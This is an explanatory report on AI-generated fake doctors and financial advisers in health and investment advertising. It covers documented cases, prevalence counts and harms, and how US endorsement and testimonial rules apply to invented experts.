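# Regulating synthetic experts in health and financial advertising

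## What is a synthetic expert, and what do advertising laws ask of a real one?

A synthetic expert is an AI-generated or AI-altered person whom an advertisement presents as a professional, such as a doctor, a pharmacist or a financial adviser. Advertisers use them to sell supplements, health apps, treatments and investments, mostly on social networks. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, found 232 Facebook accounts publishing AI-made health advice to 81.5 million followers. Governments and broadcasters were writing rules about doctors in advertisements decades before synthetic experts existed, so most legal questions about synthetic experts begin with rules written for real people.

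In 2025, an ad on Meta's platforms carried the headline "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits" but cited a gynaecologist, Dr. Miranda Harris. It linked to an article that quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist and carried a fourth doctor's byline. All of them endorsed a diet app called Beyond Body. Silverman (2026) reported in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was* that none of the doctors existed, although the app did. He and six partner newsrooms traced the operation to Kilo grupė, a company in Lithuania.

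### Invented, copied and licensed

Miranda Harris is an invented expert, and so is "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman, MD, endocrinologist", whom more than 3,000 ads in the same investigation quoted. Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* counted at least 40 different pictures of Hartman. Many were AI-generated, and others were stock images or of unknown origin. Strictly speaking, she is a synthetic expert in some ads and a conventional fake in others. Buyers are deceived in the same way in both cases, which is a reason to be wary of any rule that depends on how the advertiser made the picture.

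A copied expert looks or sounds like a real professional who never agreed to appear. One Facebook video appears to show Robert Lustig, an endocrinologist and emeritus professor at the University of California, San Francisco, recommending "liquid pearls" for weight loss, but he had no part in it. A manipulated ad showed the British surgeon Karan Rajan, who has more than five million followers on TikTok, promoting a food supplement, according to EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’*.

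The licensed avatar uses the same technology with permission. A real professional lets a company build a digital double and approves the words it speaks. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* presents one respectable use, explaining medicine to patients at scale. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, proposes in *AI-Generated Deepfakes* that the doctor must opt in, that the doctor's consent must specify where the avatar will appear, for what purpose and for how long, and that the doctor must be able to withdraw consent. A clause in an employment contract or in general terms of service would not be enough. These proposals are not law, but they show that an avatar is licensed for particular uses. If the advertiser types in a new sentence that the doctor never saw, the licensed avatar becomes a copied expert.

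The three cases differ in law mainly because only the copied expert has a victim besides the buyer. California already makes anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice or likeness in advertising without consent liable for damages and legal fees. A newer bill there would require a label on AI-generated health professionals of every kind, but, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146* (2026) analysis of the June text explains, it would give a private right to sue only to a person whose replica appears without the label. Copied doctors also have strong reasons to complain. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, warned in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) that patients might sue them over advice they never gave. (One would expect a doctor who never spoke to win such a case, but winning costs money too.)

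Elizabeth Hartman is not a real person, so nobody can sue over the theft of her identity. A complaint about her has to come from a regulator, a competitor or a buyer, and the buyer may well still think she is real.

Some personas combine invented and real identities. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found French-language YouTube channels that impersonated medical professionals and sometimes used the names of real doctors. If the face is invented but the name belongs to a real doctor, a law on digital likeness may not cover the case while an older law on names does. California's statute covers only knowing use, however, so a real Dr. Andrew Hart, if one exists, would have trouble bringing a claim against an advertiser who had made the name up.

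### Why the credential matters so much

Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality customers have to take on trust, often even after buying them. For example, someone who takes a capsule for a month to lower her blood sugar can't tell whether it worked, because diet, exercise and her other medicines also affect blood sugar. Investment products have the same problem, since a good year could come from skill or luck, or the reported returns could be made up.

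Consumers in these markets rely on an expert's credentials where in other markets they could inspect the product. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, describes professional identity as one of the things audiences use to judge health information, so a fake can exploit the authority that real clinicians have built up. The review uses the researcher Malkoç's phrase "embodied authority transfer" for the use of a real clinician's face or voice to make a false claim.

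A synthetic expert can lend authority to a claim that has no basis. In July 2026 the Guardian reported on an AI-generated doctor who had supposedly been recommending an anti-ageing product called "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max" to his patients for years. The newspaper could find no evidence that the product existed, according to IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

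Checking a doctor's credentials should be easier than checking the capsule they are selling. Many countries publish registers of doctors, and a search would expose most invented ones. But few people are likely to search while scrolling, and more visible signals can mislead. Some of the AI doctors in Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) carried Meta's blue verification badge. A register doesn't help when an ad copies a real doctor, because that doctor is listed. One physician's own mother fell for a fabricated video of her daughter, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*.

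### Four tools for controlling expert claims

Regulators have four tools for dealing with a real endocrinologist who is paid to recommend a supplement on camera, and each works differently when the apparent endocrinologist is software.

Advertising laws first require that a claim not mislead, and in many systems the advertiser must hold evidence for it before the ad runs. California's False Advertising Law, for instance, prohibits untrue or misleading statements in connection with advertisements. The doctor's recommendation involves at least two factual claims, one about the product and one about her (that she is an endocrinologist and recommends it). When the doctor is real, the dispute is usually about the product, and settling it takes studies, expert witnesses and time. If she is invented, the claim about her is false, and a regulator could in principle win on that alone.

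Disclosure is the lightest of the tools because the ad can keep running and viewers decide how much to discount its claims. The real endocrinologist has to reveal that the company paid her. For synthetic experts, lawmakers have started to require a different disclosure, that no human professional is on the screen. The California bill would require this disclosure to be "difficult to miss".

Other rules restrict who may endorse a product at all. Spain prohibits advertising products with a supposed health purpose through claimed testimony from health professionals, as Maldita.es points out. Under a ban like this, a real endocrinologist who sincerely recommends a decent supplement is still in breach, and the regulator does not have to establish whether the supplement works. Whether such a ban covers an invented expert depends on its wording. The Spanish ban applies to testimony that the ad claims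 is from a health professional, so it seems to cover a fake doctor, whereas a rule addressed to doctors themselves would not.

The last tool is pre-clearance, in which a regulator, an industry body or a licensed firm reviews and approves an ad before the public sees it. A reviewer can ask for the endocrinologist's registration number, which an invented expert does not have. But pre-clearance works only if advertisers submit their ads, and a seller who invents a doctor may not.

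A real doctor also risks losing their licence. California regulates misleading statements that licensed health professionals make to bring in business, separately from the advertising law that applies to the seller. A synthetic persona has no licence, so a disciplinary board could not have acted against Elizabeth Hartman, a persona that appeared with some 40 different faces.

Kilo adopted the first two tools for itself. On 20 November, after reporters began asking questions, it suspended sales of five apps and announced new advertising standards. *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* (Antipov, 2026) lists these as proof for medical claims, genuine reviews and labels on synthetic content. The standards would apparently still allow an invented doctor who is labelled as synthetic.

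### Actors in white coats

US television faced a similar problem in the 1950s with actors playing professionals. The National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters' *The Television Code* (1952), which took effect that March, covered dramatised ads that included statements by doctors, dentists, nurses or other professionals. The advertiser had to either use real members of the profession "reciting actual experience" or make plain from the presentation itself that the scene was a dramatisation. Legislators now propose a strikingly similar rule for AI. The code also required stations to refuse advertisers whose claims they had good reason to doubt. It was voluntary, and the main penalty for a station that flouted it was losing the right to display a seal.

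By 2013 the networks had a much stricter rule. *Is There a Doctor in the House?* (Colaninno 2013), by an advertising clearance specialist at the law firm Reed Smith, describes this "Persons in White" rule, which barred health professionals, and actors playing them, from ads for over-the-counter products or anything else with a medical claim. Nutritionists and pharmacists counted as health professionals. Ads for prescription medicines were exempt, presumably because a real doctor still had to prescribe the drug. A white coat alone triggered the rule, since viewers would take the wearer for a doctor even if the actor never claimed to be one.

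The networks had moved from labelling fake doctors to banning all doctors, real or fake, from this kind of ad. They could enforce the rule because there were few networks and their editors reviewed commercials before broadcast. An AI-generated woman with a stethoscope is the same device as an actor in a doctor's coat, but her ads can run without a network editor's approval.

### Who makes the ad

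An ad with a synthetic expert usually involves several businesses. The seller owns the product and collects the revenue. An affiliate (an independent marketer on commission) or an advertising agency writes the script and picks the face. An avatar tool turns the script into footage of a talking person, often using a generative model from a different company, the model provider. A platform such as Instagram or TikTok charges to show the ad, and a payment firm processes the buyer's card.

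Each party in this chain knows only part of what is going on, and much of the later argument about liability depends on who knows what. The seller knows what evidence there is for the supplement but may never have read the script. The affiliate knows that the doctor is fake but may not know whether the capsules do anything. The company behind the avatar tool processes every word of the script, but the same words could be used in a comedy sketch. The payment firm doesn't see the ad, though it does see many of the refund requests.

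404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how Harry Chang, a content creator in New Zealand, made an AI video promoting a liver product for the supplement company Rosabella. He copied the script from another account's video and said he earned $67,420 from sales through TikTok Shop, the platform's own marketplace. The article also reports advice to match the avatar to the customer, so that a 50-year-old buyer sees a 50-year-old.

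Subsidiaries, companies in which Kilo had invested and outside partners sold the products, and the network advertised through more than 90 Facebook pages featuring fake doctors, scientists and influencers. About eight in ten of the ads that Indicator analysed led to websites made to look like health news, where readers met a second set of invented experts before reaching anything that looked like a shop. One former marketing employee told Silverman that Facebook advertising for some individual products cost between €1.5 million and €2.5 million a month.

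One person can also fill every role in the chain. Antipov reports that a Guardian journalist with no special technical skills built an online supplement shop and 12 AI personas to advertise it in a single working day, for less than £100. She never launched the shop, so the experiment is good evidence that the ads are cheap to make but doesn't show whether a platform would have accepted them.

### Two test cases

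Two hypothetical ads help to show where the rules bite.

In the first, an AI-generated endocrinologist says of a blood-sugar supplement, "I recommend this to my patients." An affiliate made the video, and it appears in the US, the UK, Germany and South Korea. Similar ads already exist: The Next Web describes avatars claiming that turmeric lowers high blood sugar while they push supplements. The ad claims that the speaker is an endocrinologist, that she has patients, that she recommends the product to them and, by implication, that she does so because it works. The first three claims are false however good the supplement is. An "AI-generated" label might correct the first, but it is hard to reconcile with the second and third, which describe a medical practice that does not exist. An official of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, made a similar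 point in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026): an avatar cannot have used a product or felt its benefits. It also cannot have prescribed one. A diabetic who believes the ad may not only waste money on the supplement but also cut back on medicine that works.

The countries do not all rely on the same tools. The US, for instance, mostly acts against supplement claims after they appear, while South Korea requires supplement ads to be reviewed in advance. The same fifteen-second video may therefore break different kinds of rules in different countries.

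In the second ad, an AI-generated "former fund manager" says that a trading app returned 18% last year. The seller is offshore and has no licence to offer investments in any country where the ad runs. To check the 18% figure, the viewer would need audited accounts, which an unlicensed seller is unlikely to publish, so she relies on the man's career instead. Calling him a "former" manager explains in advance why no current register lists him. Unlike the supplement ad, this one also raises the question of whether the seller may invite the public to invest at all, with or without an expert. If the seller and the affiliate are both abroad, the platform and the payment firm may be the only businesses in the chain with an office in the viewer's country.

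## How common are these ads, and what harm have they done?

No published study seems to measure what share of health or investment ads show a synthetic expert. Fact-checkers, reporters and regulators have counted the cases they could find, but some counted accounts while others counted videos, paid ads or companies that broke the law, so their totals can't be meaningfully added together. Most of the totals also mix invented experts with copies of real ones, and AI video with edited ordinary footage.

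### Accounts and videos

The 232 Facebook accounts in an investigation by Maldita.es had 81.5 million followers in total, but those that used AI-generated doctors had only about 11 million. The researchers collected the accounts over five days in August 2026. Some had appeared in users' feeds, and the researchers found the rest by searching the followers of those first accounts. They identified AI-made content by the watermarks that generation tools leave and by flaws such as garbled text. AI-generated characters posed as doctors on 36.2% of the accounts. That works out at 84 accounts, which matches the 37 profiles that Maldita.es classed as supposed doctors plus 47 health-tip pages that used AI doctors to look credible. The other 148 accounts were "grandmothers", Amish characters, coaches and healers, and they had 70.7 million followers.

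A smaller Maldita.es study of Instagram, from July 2026, covers only self-described doctors. The 25 accounts had 3.6 million followers but 397 million views, and several had more than 200 times as many views as followers, which Maldita.es attributes to Instagram's recommendation algorithms. The same person can view a video more than once, and a single video about dissolving kidney stones with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice accounts for 49 million of the views. Nearly all the accounts were less than a year old, and their operators freely change characters. For example, the account now called Dr. Marlon Campbell first featured a lemon in a white coat. Sixteen of the 25 accounts sold products from their profiles, mostly supplements.

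By January 2026, Indicator had listed more than two dozen synthetic health professionals on five services, with 8.5 million followers between them. Some may also be in the Maldita.es lists. One, a "Dr. John Valentine" in surgical scrubs, told his 1.3 million followers that soaking their feet in hydrogen peroxide would reset the immune system overnight. When the writer Taylor Coffman told a relative that this was nonsense, the relative replied that Valentine was a doctor and Coffman was not.

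All of these lists began with a search for fakes, so they can't show how often an ordinary user sees one. Measuring that requires choosing the videos first and checking them afterwards. The Korea Health Promotion Institute did this with the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on "senior health" posted in April 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *2 in 10 health videos featuring 'expert' doctors are fake, study finds* that 42 of them were AI-made, 24 impersonated medical professionals and only six featured real experts. This is probably the most useful rate so far, though it covers one topic in one country. Lee's article calls the videos advertisements, but the institute chose them by topic and views, so some may not have been selling anything.

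The Next Web reported that Hallam, a British marketing agency, found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos in a sample of 1,198 from TikTok. The share was 84% among clips that came up in searches for "health tips". The 40% is close to the Korean 42%, but it doesn't show how common fake doctors are, because "AI-generated content" is a much wider category.

### Paid ads

Many of these accounts reach people without paid advertising. Paid ads are better documented, at least in the EU, where Meta publishes audience figures for individual ads.

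The largest collection is in *Clickbait Cures* (2026) by Reset Tech, a technology policy nonprofit. The researchers searched by product rather than by the faces in the ads. They listed 390 supplements and similar goods whose sellers made implausible medical claims, then pulled matching ads from the public archives of Meta and Google. They found 350,549 Facebook ads from 22,320 pages, most of them from 2023 onwards. They found only 2,073 Google ads, partly because Google's archive doesn't allow searches by the words in an ad.

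The Facebook ads had a combined EU reach of 878 million, nearly twice the population of the EU. Facebook counts the unique users who saw each ad, and Reset Tech added those counts, so someone who saw twenty of the ads is counted twenty times.

Nobody knows how many of the 350,549 ads showed a doctor. Reset Tech found 350 public figures named in the text of the ads, and at least 230 of them were real medical professionals. The researchers consider this a significant undercount because many ads use a famous doctor's face without the name. Some ads show a real doctor's photo above an invented home remedy, and others use an edited picture in which the doctor holds the product. Some are deepfake videos, and a few seem to feature doctors who don't exist. The total of 350,549 is therefore not a count of deepfakes. Keyword searches were especially bad at finding video ads, so the sample probably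 contains too little AI video.

Silverman and his partners studied a single company's network, Kilo's, and found more than 70 fake doctor and health-expert personas across more than 30,000 Meta ads and hundreds of linked articles. Not all of the personas were AI-made. Meta showed the ads in their sample more than 400 million times in the EU between June 2025 and June 2026. That figure may count the same person many times, and it excludes the US, which former employees described as Kilo's main target, because Meta doesn't publish comparable data there.

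The New York Times examined hundreds of social media ads for an investigation in July 2026. McEvoy (2026), in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*, describes a pattern of avatars dressed as physicians or practitioners of traditional Eastern medicine, with fabricated credentials and offices, and recurring American flags and suburban settings. One ad claimed that a herbal supplement treated kidney disease better than medication. The ads are good evidence of a shared style, but they were picked for a news investigation, so they can't show how common such ads are.

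Copying of real experts is better documented in individual cases than in overall numbers. *Revealed* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the case of David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. Someone altered footage of a conference talk so that he appeared to discuss the menopause and recommend a probiotic. The most popular video had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account. The same account had copied a former head of Public Health England and, apparently, the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich, also on the menopause. Whoever ran it evidently cared more about a person looking authoritative on a stage than about their field.

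*Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads*, by the UK consumer organisation Which?, is based on roughly a dozen Facebook and Instagram ads and does not estimate how common such ads are. Chen's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* names the superintendent of Taipei Veterans General Hospital and the chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital among the doctors impersonated in Taiwan. Many of the island's most respected physicians now repeatedly issue the same denial.

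### The Korean figure

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety identified more than 96,700 illegal online ads for food and pharmaceutical products in 2024. That count includes all illegal ads, whether or not advertisers used AI to make them. Euronews' *South Korea says advertisers must label AI-generated ads* (2025), an Associated Press story, gives the number correctly, but readers could easily misunderstand it because the article is about AI advertising. Parameter, a news site, misreported it as nearly 97,000 "AI-generated food and drug ads".

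The trend doesn't suggest that AI drove the whole total either. The ministry found around 59,000 illegal ads in 2023 (Parameter dates this figure to 2021) and 68,950 in the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 pace was slightly slower than that of 2024, even though AI video was getting cheaper and much more convincing. These totals also depend on how hard officials look, so a fall may not mean fewer ads. Korean officials say AI has made false ads harder to monitor and detect, which is a reason to expect they are missing some.

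The ministry's AI-specific cases are far fewer. In December 2025, NutraIngredients' *‘NMN for cell repair, lesser white hair’* (2025) reported that the ministry had blocked ads in which AI-generated doctors promoted an anti-ageing ingredient. In 2026 the ministry caught 26 companies using AI personas and images to sell more than 60,000 diet products, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used in Deceptive Diet Product Advertising in South Korea* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary. Even these cases mix AI with other methods. *Firms used celebrity videos, AI images to falsely market regular food* (Kim, 2026) describes 11 companies that used celebrity videos as well as AI images to sell ordinary food as a treatment for vertigo and tinnitus.

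One case involves both a clearly invented doctor and sales figures. In June 2026 the ministry referred a distributor to prosecutors over a virtual middle-aged doctor who had told viewers that products made from vitamin C and yeast could reduce their "body age". Asia Business Daily's *Distributor Referred to Prosecution for Exaggerated Advertising with AI-Generated Fake Doctor* puts sales at about 650,000 units and 8.1 billion won (over $5 million) in nine months. The ministry had asked platforms to take the videos down in November 2025, but the sales period ran until May 2026. The figures cover all sales in that period, so they don't show how many buyers had seen the doctor, and a referral to prosecutors is not a conviction.

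### Investment ads

The evidence on synthetic financial experts is thinner and mostly concerns copies of real people. In 2025 Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, wrote about deepfakes of himself that invited people to join an investment group. His newspaper found more than 1,700 ads on Facebook and Instagram, which had reached over 970,000 users in the EU, according to Meta's archive. The ads included doctored still images as well as videos. It is not known how much money people lost through them.

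The clearest case of financial loss is a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, whose leaked records the Guardian and other newsrooms examined in 2025. It took about $35 million from more than 6,000 people. Many had responded to fake ads and news stories, some of which used deepfakes of Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist. The $35 million covers all the victims, however they were recruited, and most of the persuasion happened over the phone, after the ad. There seems to be no published count for invented advisers like the "former fund manager" in the second test case, perhaps because there is no real person to notice the ad and complain.

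Health and investment ads may share some infrastructure. Reset Tech found that some pages in its sample also advertised investment schemes, and it excluded those ads from its totals. Which? noticed that several health sites had the same registered address in Reykjavik that it had found when investigating Quantum AI, a bogus trading scheme. The shared address is weak evidence of a link, because the sites may simply use the same privacy service to hide their owners.

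### Illness, lost money and damaged names

The best-documented physical harm from a product promoted in these ads is a salmonella outbreak that US health officials traced to Rosabella moringa capsules. Affiliates such as Harry Chang had promoted the brand with AI videos. The CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) lists ten people in eight states, aged 61 to 78. Three went to hospital and none died. The true number of cases was probably much higher, since many people recover without seeing a doctor. The strains resisted all the antibiotics commonly recommended for salmonella. Seven of the eight patients interviewed had taken Rosabella capsules. The FDA, which regulates supplements in the US, traced capsules that seven patients had bought online, and a sample from one patient's home matched the outbreak strain. Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, recalled 52 lots in February 2026.

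The evidence linking AI doctors to the outbreak is much weaker. McEvoy describes Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old with an autoimmune condition, who ordered a moringa supplement after seeing Facebook ads and later learned that some of the pills were contaminated. McEvoy gives no indication that Wundrow fell ill or that the ads she saw featured an AI expert. 404 Media did find hundreds of AI-generated videos for Rosabella, which had earlier denied using AI-generated accounts. A competitor is suing Ambrosia over the "doctors" in some of the videos, but that lawsuit mainly concerns beetroot products. The investigators never found the source of the contamination. The capsules would have been the same if a real doctor had recommended them, but the advertising could have affected how many people took them.

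Other documented harms are smaller, and most are financial. A woman with type 2 diabetes, whom Which? calls Denise, paid £19.95 for a glucose monitor advertised as needing no finger-pricking and received a device that measures blood oxygen. Which? also found ads for a bee venom cream that impersonated the dermatologist Emma Craythorne. In a single unverified online review, a buyer of the cream wrote that they had needed steroids after a bad reaction. Some of the AI doctors on Facebook sent followers to websites that asked for a phone number and, according to the small print, charged €1.45 per text message.

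The largest sum comes from a criminal network in Sofia that sold fake supplements across Europe using deepfakes and manipulated images of well-known people. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Fuel Massive International Dietary Supplement Scam* (2026), another AI-written summary, puts the takings at over €240 million. The scheme began in 2019, when convincing AI video of a named person was still hard to make, so AI can't account for all of the takings.

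Doctors who are impersonated lose time and control over how their names are used. Craythorne told Which? that a patient had contacted her about a glucose monitor he had seen on an account impersonating her. He wanted to buy it for his wife, who found drawing blood painful. Craythorne and her team had sent Meta "countless emails".

Doctors worry most about people who stop effective treatment, but that harm from these ads is still presumed. Reset Tech found 1,221 ads attacking metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, some with made-up patients who had given it up for a supplement. In February 2026 alone, 97 German ads used the same story of a person who had abandoned metformin after five years. Nobody seems to have counted how many people with diabetes have stopped taking metformin because of an ad. They would be hard to find, since a clinic that sees a patient with dangerously high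 blood sugar has little reason to ask about Facebook ads.

The danger from what some products contain is better established than the danger of missed treatment. One of the weight-loss products in Reset Tech's sample contained a drug that had left the US market because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke in some people, according to The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Regulators had flagged 76 of the 390 products as illegal, unsafe or harmful.

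### Does the doctor sell the product?

The case for special rules on synthetic experts, beyond ordinary rules on false health claims, depends partly on whether fake credentials affect sales. Experiments with real experts suggest that they do. In *Communicating Doctors' Consensus Persistently Increases COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2022), Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told a random part of a Czech national sample that 90% of doctors trusted the vaccines. Most people had guessed far lower. Vaccination in the informed group rose by about four percentage points, and the difference was still there nine months later. In a small brain-imaging experiment on financial decisions by Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2009), 24 volunteers chose between a sure payment and a lottery, and their choices moved towards an economist's advice when they saw it.

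These experiments measured what people did, which is better evidence than whether they said they liked an ad. But the vaccine message was true and described the whole profession, whereas a synthetic doctor is a single unfamiliar figure promoting a product. Neither experiment tested an AI-generated expert or a supplement. McEvoy also cites a survey of 482 social media users, in which those who saw more unverified wellness content were more likely to accept false health beliefs. The survey can't show whether the exposure or the beliefs came first.

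Facebook's tools let advertisers compare versions of an ad cheaply, so a seller can find out within days whether an ad with a cardiologist sells more than one showing only the product. Many ads in Reset Tech's sample follow the same formula across languages and products. They give the name and title of a doctor, typically a cardiologist, urologist or general practitioner, and then a short quotation recommending a simple alternative to conventional care. Sellers pay for every ad, so they presumably wouldn't keep using doctors if it didn't work, but they also copy each other, and the formula can spread without anyone testing it.

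In the Maldita.es figures, however, Facebook accounts with grandmothers, healers and Amish characters had nearly four times as many followers on average as accounts with AI doctors. Natalia Martín, a psychologist consulted by Maldita.es, suggests that people who distrust conventional medicine may find such characters more believable. Follower counts don't measure sales, so fake doctors may still help sell capsules, but sellers who could no longer use them would have other characters to turn to.

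## Do general endorsement and testimonial rules cover an expert who does not exist?

General advertising law in the US, the EU and the UK covers invented experts, although most of it does not mention AI. All three ban false statements that affect what people buy, and "I am an endocrinologist" is false when there is no such person. Penalties are harder to impose. A 2024 US rule lets the government seek fines of more than $50,000 for each fake testimonial, but it covers testimonials from customers and celebrities and may not apply to an invented doctor who never claims to have used the product.

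### Section 5 and the Endorsement Guides

The main US law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's long-standing policy, an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and the misleading part is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. When an ad targets a particular group, such as 70-year-olds, the agency considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group.

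The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how Section 5 applies to endorsements. The Guides interpret the law, so in court the FTC still has to prove a breach of Section 5 itself. They define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the view of a party other than the advertiser. That party could "be or appear to be" an individual, a group or an institution.

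The FTC added the words "appear to be" in 2023. One commenter found them ambiguous and suggested that the agency name virtual influencers (computer-generated characters who promote products on social media) if it meant them. The agency rejected the criticism in its explanatory notice, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), saying it meant the wording to cover virtual influencers, writers of fake reviews and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". Elizabeth Hartman, the endocrinologist shown with some 40 different faces, is therefore an endorser under the Guides whether a given picture of her came from an AI model or a stock library.

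Advertisers are liable for misleading or unsubstantiated statements that they make through endorsers. Advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may also be liable if they know, or should know, that an endorsement is deceptive, and that probably includes an affiliate who invents a doctor. (Whether toolmakers share the blame was the issue in the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing tool.)

Real endorsers can be liable too. In one example in the Guides, a dermatologist reads a study with flaws so serious that it proves nothing, then calls an acne treatment "clinically proven." The dermatologist is liable because someone with that training should have noticed the flaws. If the dermatologist is invented, the FTC has one fewer defendant, and the public is no longer protected by the one person involved who had a professional reason to read the study.

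### Why a label doesn't rescue the endocrinologist

Under Section 255.3 of the FTC's Guides, anyone an ad presents as an expert must have the qualifications for that expertise. The expert must also have used it to examine or test the product as thoroughly as someone with that training normally would. A doctor who says a drug will lower cholesterol by 50 points, having read only letters from happy customers or a rodent study, fails the second requirement. An "engineer" who endorses a car but trained in chemical engineering fails the first. The diet-app ad headlined "Cardiologist Warns" would also have failed the first, even if Dr. Miranda Harris had existed, because the ad cited her as a gynaecologist.

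The invented endocrinologist in the first test case has no qualifications and has examined nothing. The affiliate could add a large "AI-generated" label to the video.

For testimonials from ordinary customers, the Guides let advertisers either use actual customers or clearly disclose that the people on screen are not customers. Section 255.3 has no equivalent choice for experts. In its closest example, a doctor with little experience of hearing problems might endorse a hearing aid if the ad clearly discloses the limits of the doctor's expertise, but the doctor still has to be real.

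The label "AI-generated" is also ambiguous. It would be equally true of a licensed avatar of a real endocrinologist who had tested the supplement, so a viewer could read it and still believe that a real doctor stood behind the advice. The Guides require that nothing else in an ad contradict a disclosure, and "I recommend this to my patients" contradicts this one. The FTC also has some evidence that small disclaimers do little. When it tested ads whose testimonials carried the line "Results not typical", or a stronger version, neither wording did enough to stop people from thinking the results were typical. A warning about a fake doctor is a different message, though, and might work better.

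A seller's lawyer would probably cite two other examples in the Guides. In one, two shoppers in a commercial chat about laundry detergent, and in the other, an unfamiliar announcer praises a painkiller. Neither is an endorsement, because the shoppers are obviously fictional and the announcer speaks only for the manufacturer. A cartoon doctor, or a synthetic one with an unmissable notice that she is a character, could be treated the same way, and then Section 255.3 would not apply.

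This argument is sound within its limits, but it works only if viewers understand that no doctor is recommending the supplement, which removes the reason for putting a doctor in the ad. The claim that the supplement lowers blood sugar would also become the seller's own, and the seller would need scientific evidence for it.

An advertiser can use a synthetic face lawfully in some cases. Under the Guides, an endorsement that carries someone else's picture is deceptive only if the picture misrepresents something material about the endorser. If a real pharmacist tested a product and wrote the endorsement, an AI-generated pharmacist could probably read it out, so long as the image did not exaggerate, say, the real pharmacist's age or experience. The FTC's example of a violation is an acne advertiser that illustrated genuine testimonials with stock photos of people with near-perfect skin.

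The "former fund manager" in the second test case fails Section 255.3 for the same reasons as the endocrinologist. The Guides recognize expertise gained through experience as well as study, but he has no past career. The seller would also need evidence for the 18% return.

### The 2024 rule and the missing expert

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* took effect in October 2024. Unlike the Guides, it is binding law, and courts can impose civil penalties on businesses that knowingly break it. Businesses may not create or sell testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the person giving them exists, whether that person has used or had experience with the product, or what that experience was. They also may not publish such testimonials about their own products if they knew or should have known about the misrepresentation.

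The rule's ban on testimonials from people who do not exist covers only "consumer" and "celebrity" testimonials. A consumer testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to believe reflects the views or experiences of a consumer who has "purchased, used, or otherwise had experience with" the product. The definition of a celebrity testimonial has the same experience requirement but applies to well-known people. Neither definition mentions experts, so whether the ban covers an invented doctor depends largely on whether the script suggests that the doctor has experience with the product.

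| Line spoken by the invented endocrinologist | Does the 2024 rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| "This supplement lowers blood sugar." | Probably not, because she reports no experience with the product |
| "I recommend this to my patients." | Unclear, because recommending a product may or may not count as experience with it |
| "My patients' readings fell within a month." | More likely, because she reports results that she observed |
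| "I take it myself every morning." | Yes, because she claims to be a user |

The first test ad uses the second line. One argument for applying the rule is that the FTC treats as a consumer anyone who has purchased, used or otherwise had experience with a product, and rejected a commenter's claim that a consumer has to be a buyer. A doctor who gives patients a supplement and sees what happens has experience with it in the ordinary sense. The definition also depends on what viewers are likely to believe, so it does not matter that the practice and the patients are imaginary.

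However, the Endorsement Guides treat consumers and experts in separate sections, and the FTC carried only consumers and celebrities over into the rule. It acknowledged that the Guides address a broader range of conduct. Courts also tend to interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the words before it, which here are "purchased" and "used". And few viewers would call an endocrinologist in a white coat a consumer. The narrower reading, which leaves experts out, is probably the stronger one, though no court seems to have decided the point.

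The uncertainty favours sellers even if the broader reading is right. To win civil penalties, the FTC must show that the defendant knew the conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or that the circumstances imply such knowledge. A seller could cite the definitions and argue that the rule appeared to be about customers.

The FTC's testimonials rule covers anyone "purportedly giving" a testimonial, and its ban on misrepresenting that the speaker exists would be pointless if speakers had to exist. Sellers therefore have a weaker argument that the rule leaves out avatars because the FTC uses "individual" in it to mean a single human being. They could point to the contrast with the agency's separate March 2024 proposal on impersonation, which suggested a definition that included fictitious people.

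The FTC chose not to ban all AI characters from testimonials. Its first draft would have banned testimonials by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would cover satire and other honest speech, and the agency accepted that the draft might also prohibit virtual influencers who deceive nobody. It therefore limited the final rule to material misrepresentations. FTC staff guidance on TikTok's ready-made Symphony avatars confirms that the rule does not generally ban AI-generated avatars. Using an avatar can still break the rule if the underlying testimonial is fake or false, and it can violate Section 5 in other ways.

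The staff also distinguish opinion from experience. The rule does not apply to people who say they like a product when they don't, so a real doctor who insincerely says "I recommend this" is outside the rule if the line is merely an opinion. The same line from an invented doctor breaks the rule if it implies enough experience to count as a testimonial, because the doctor does not exist.

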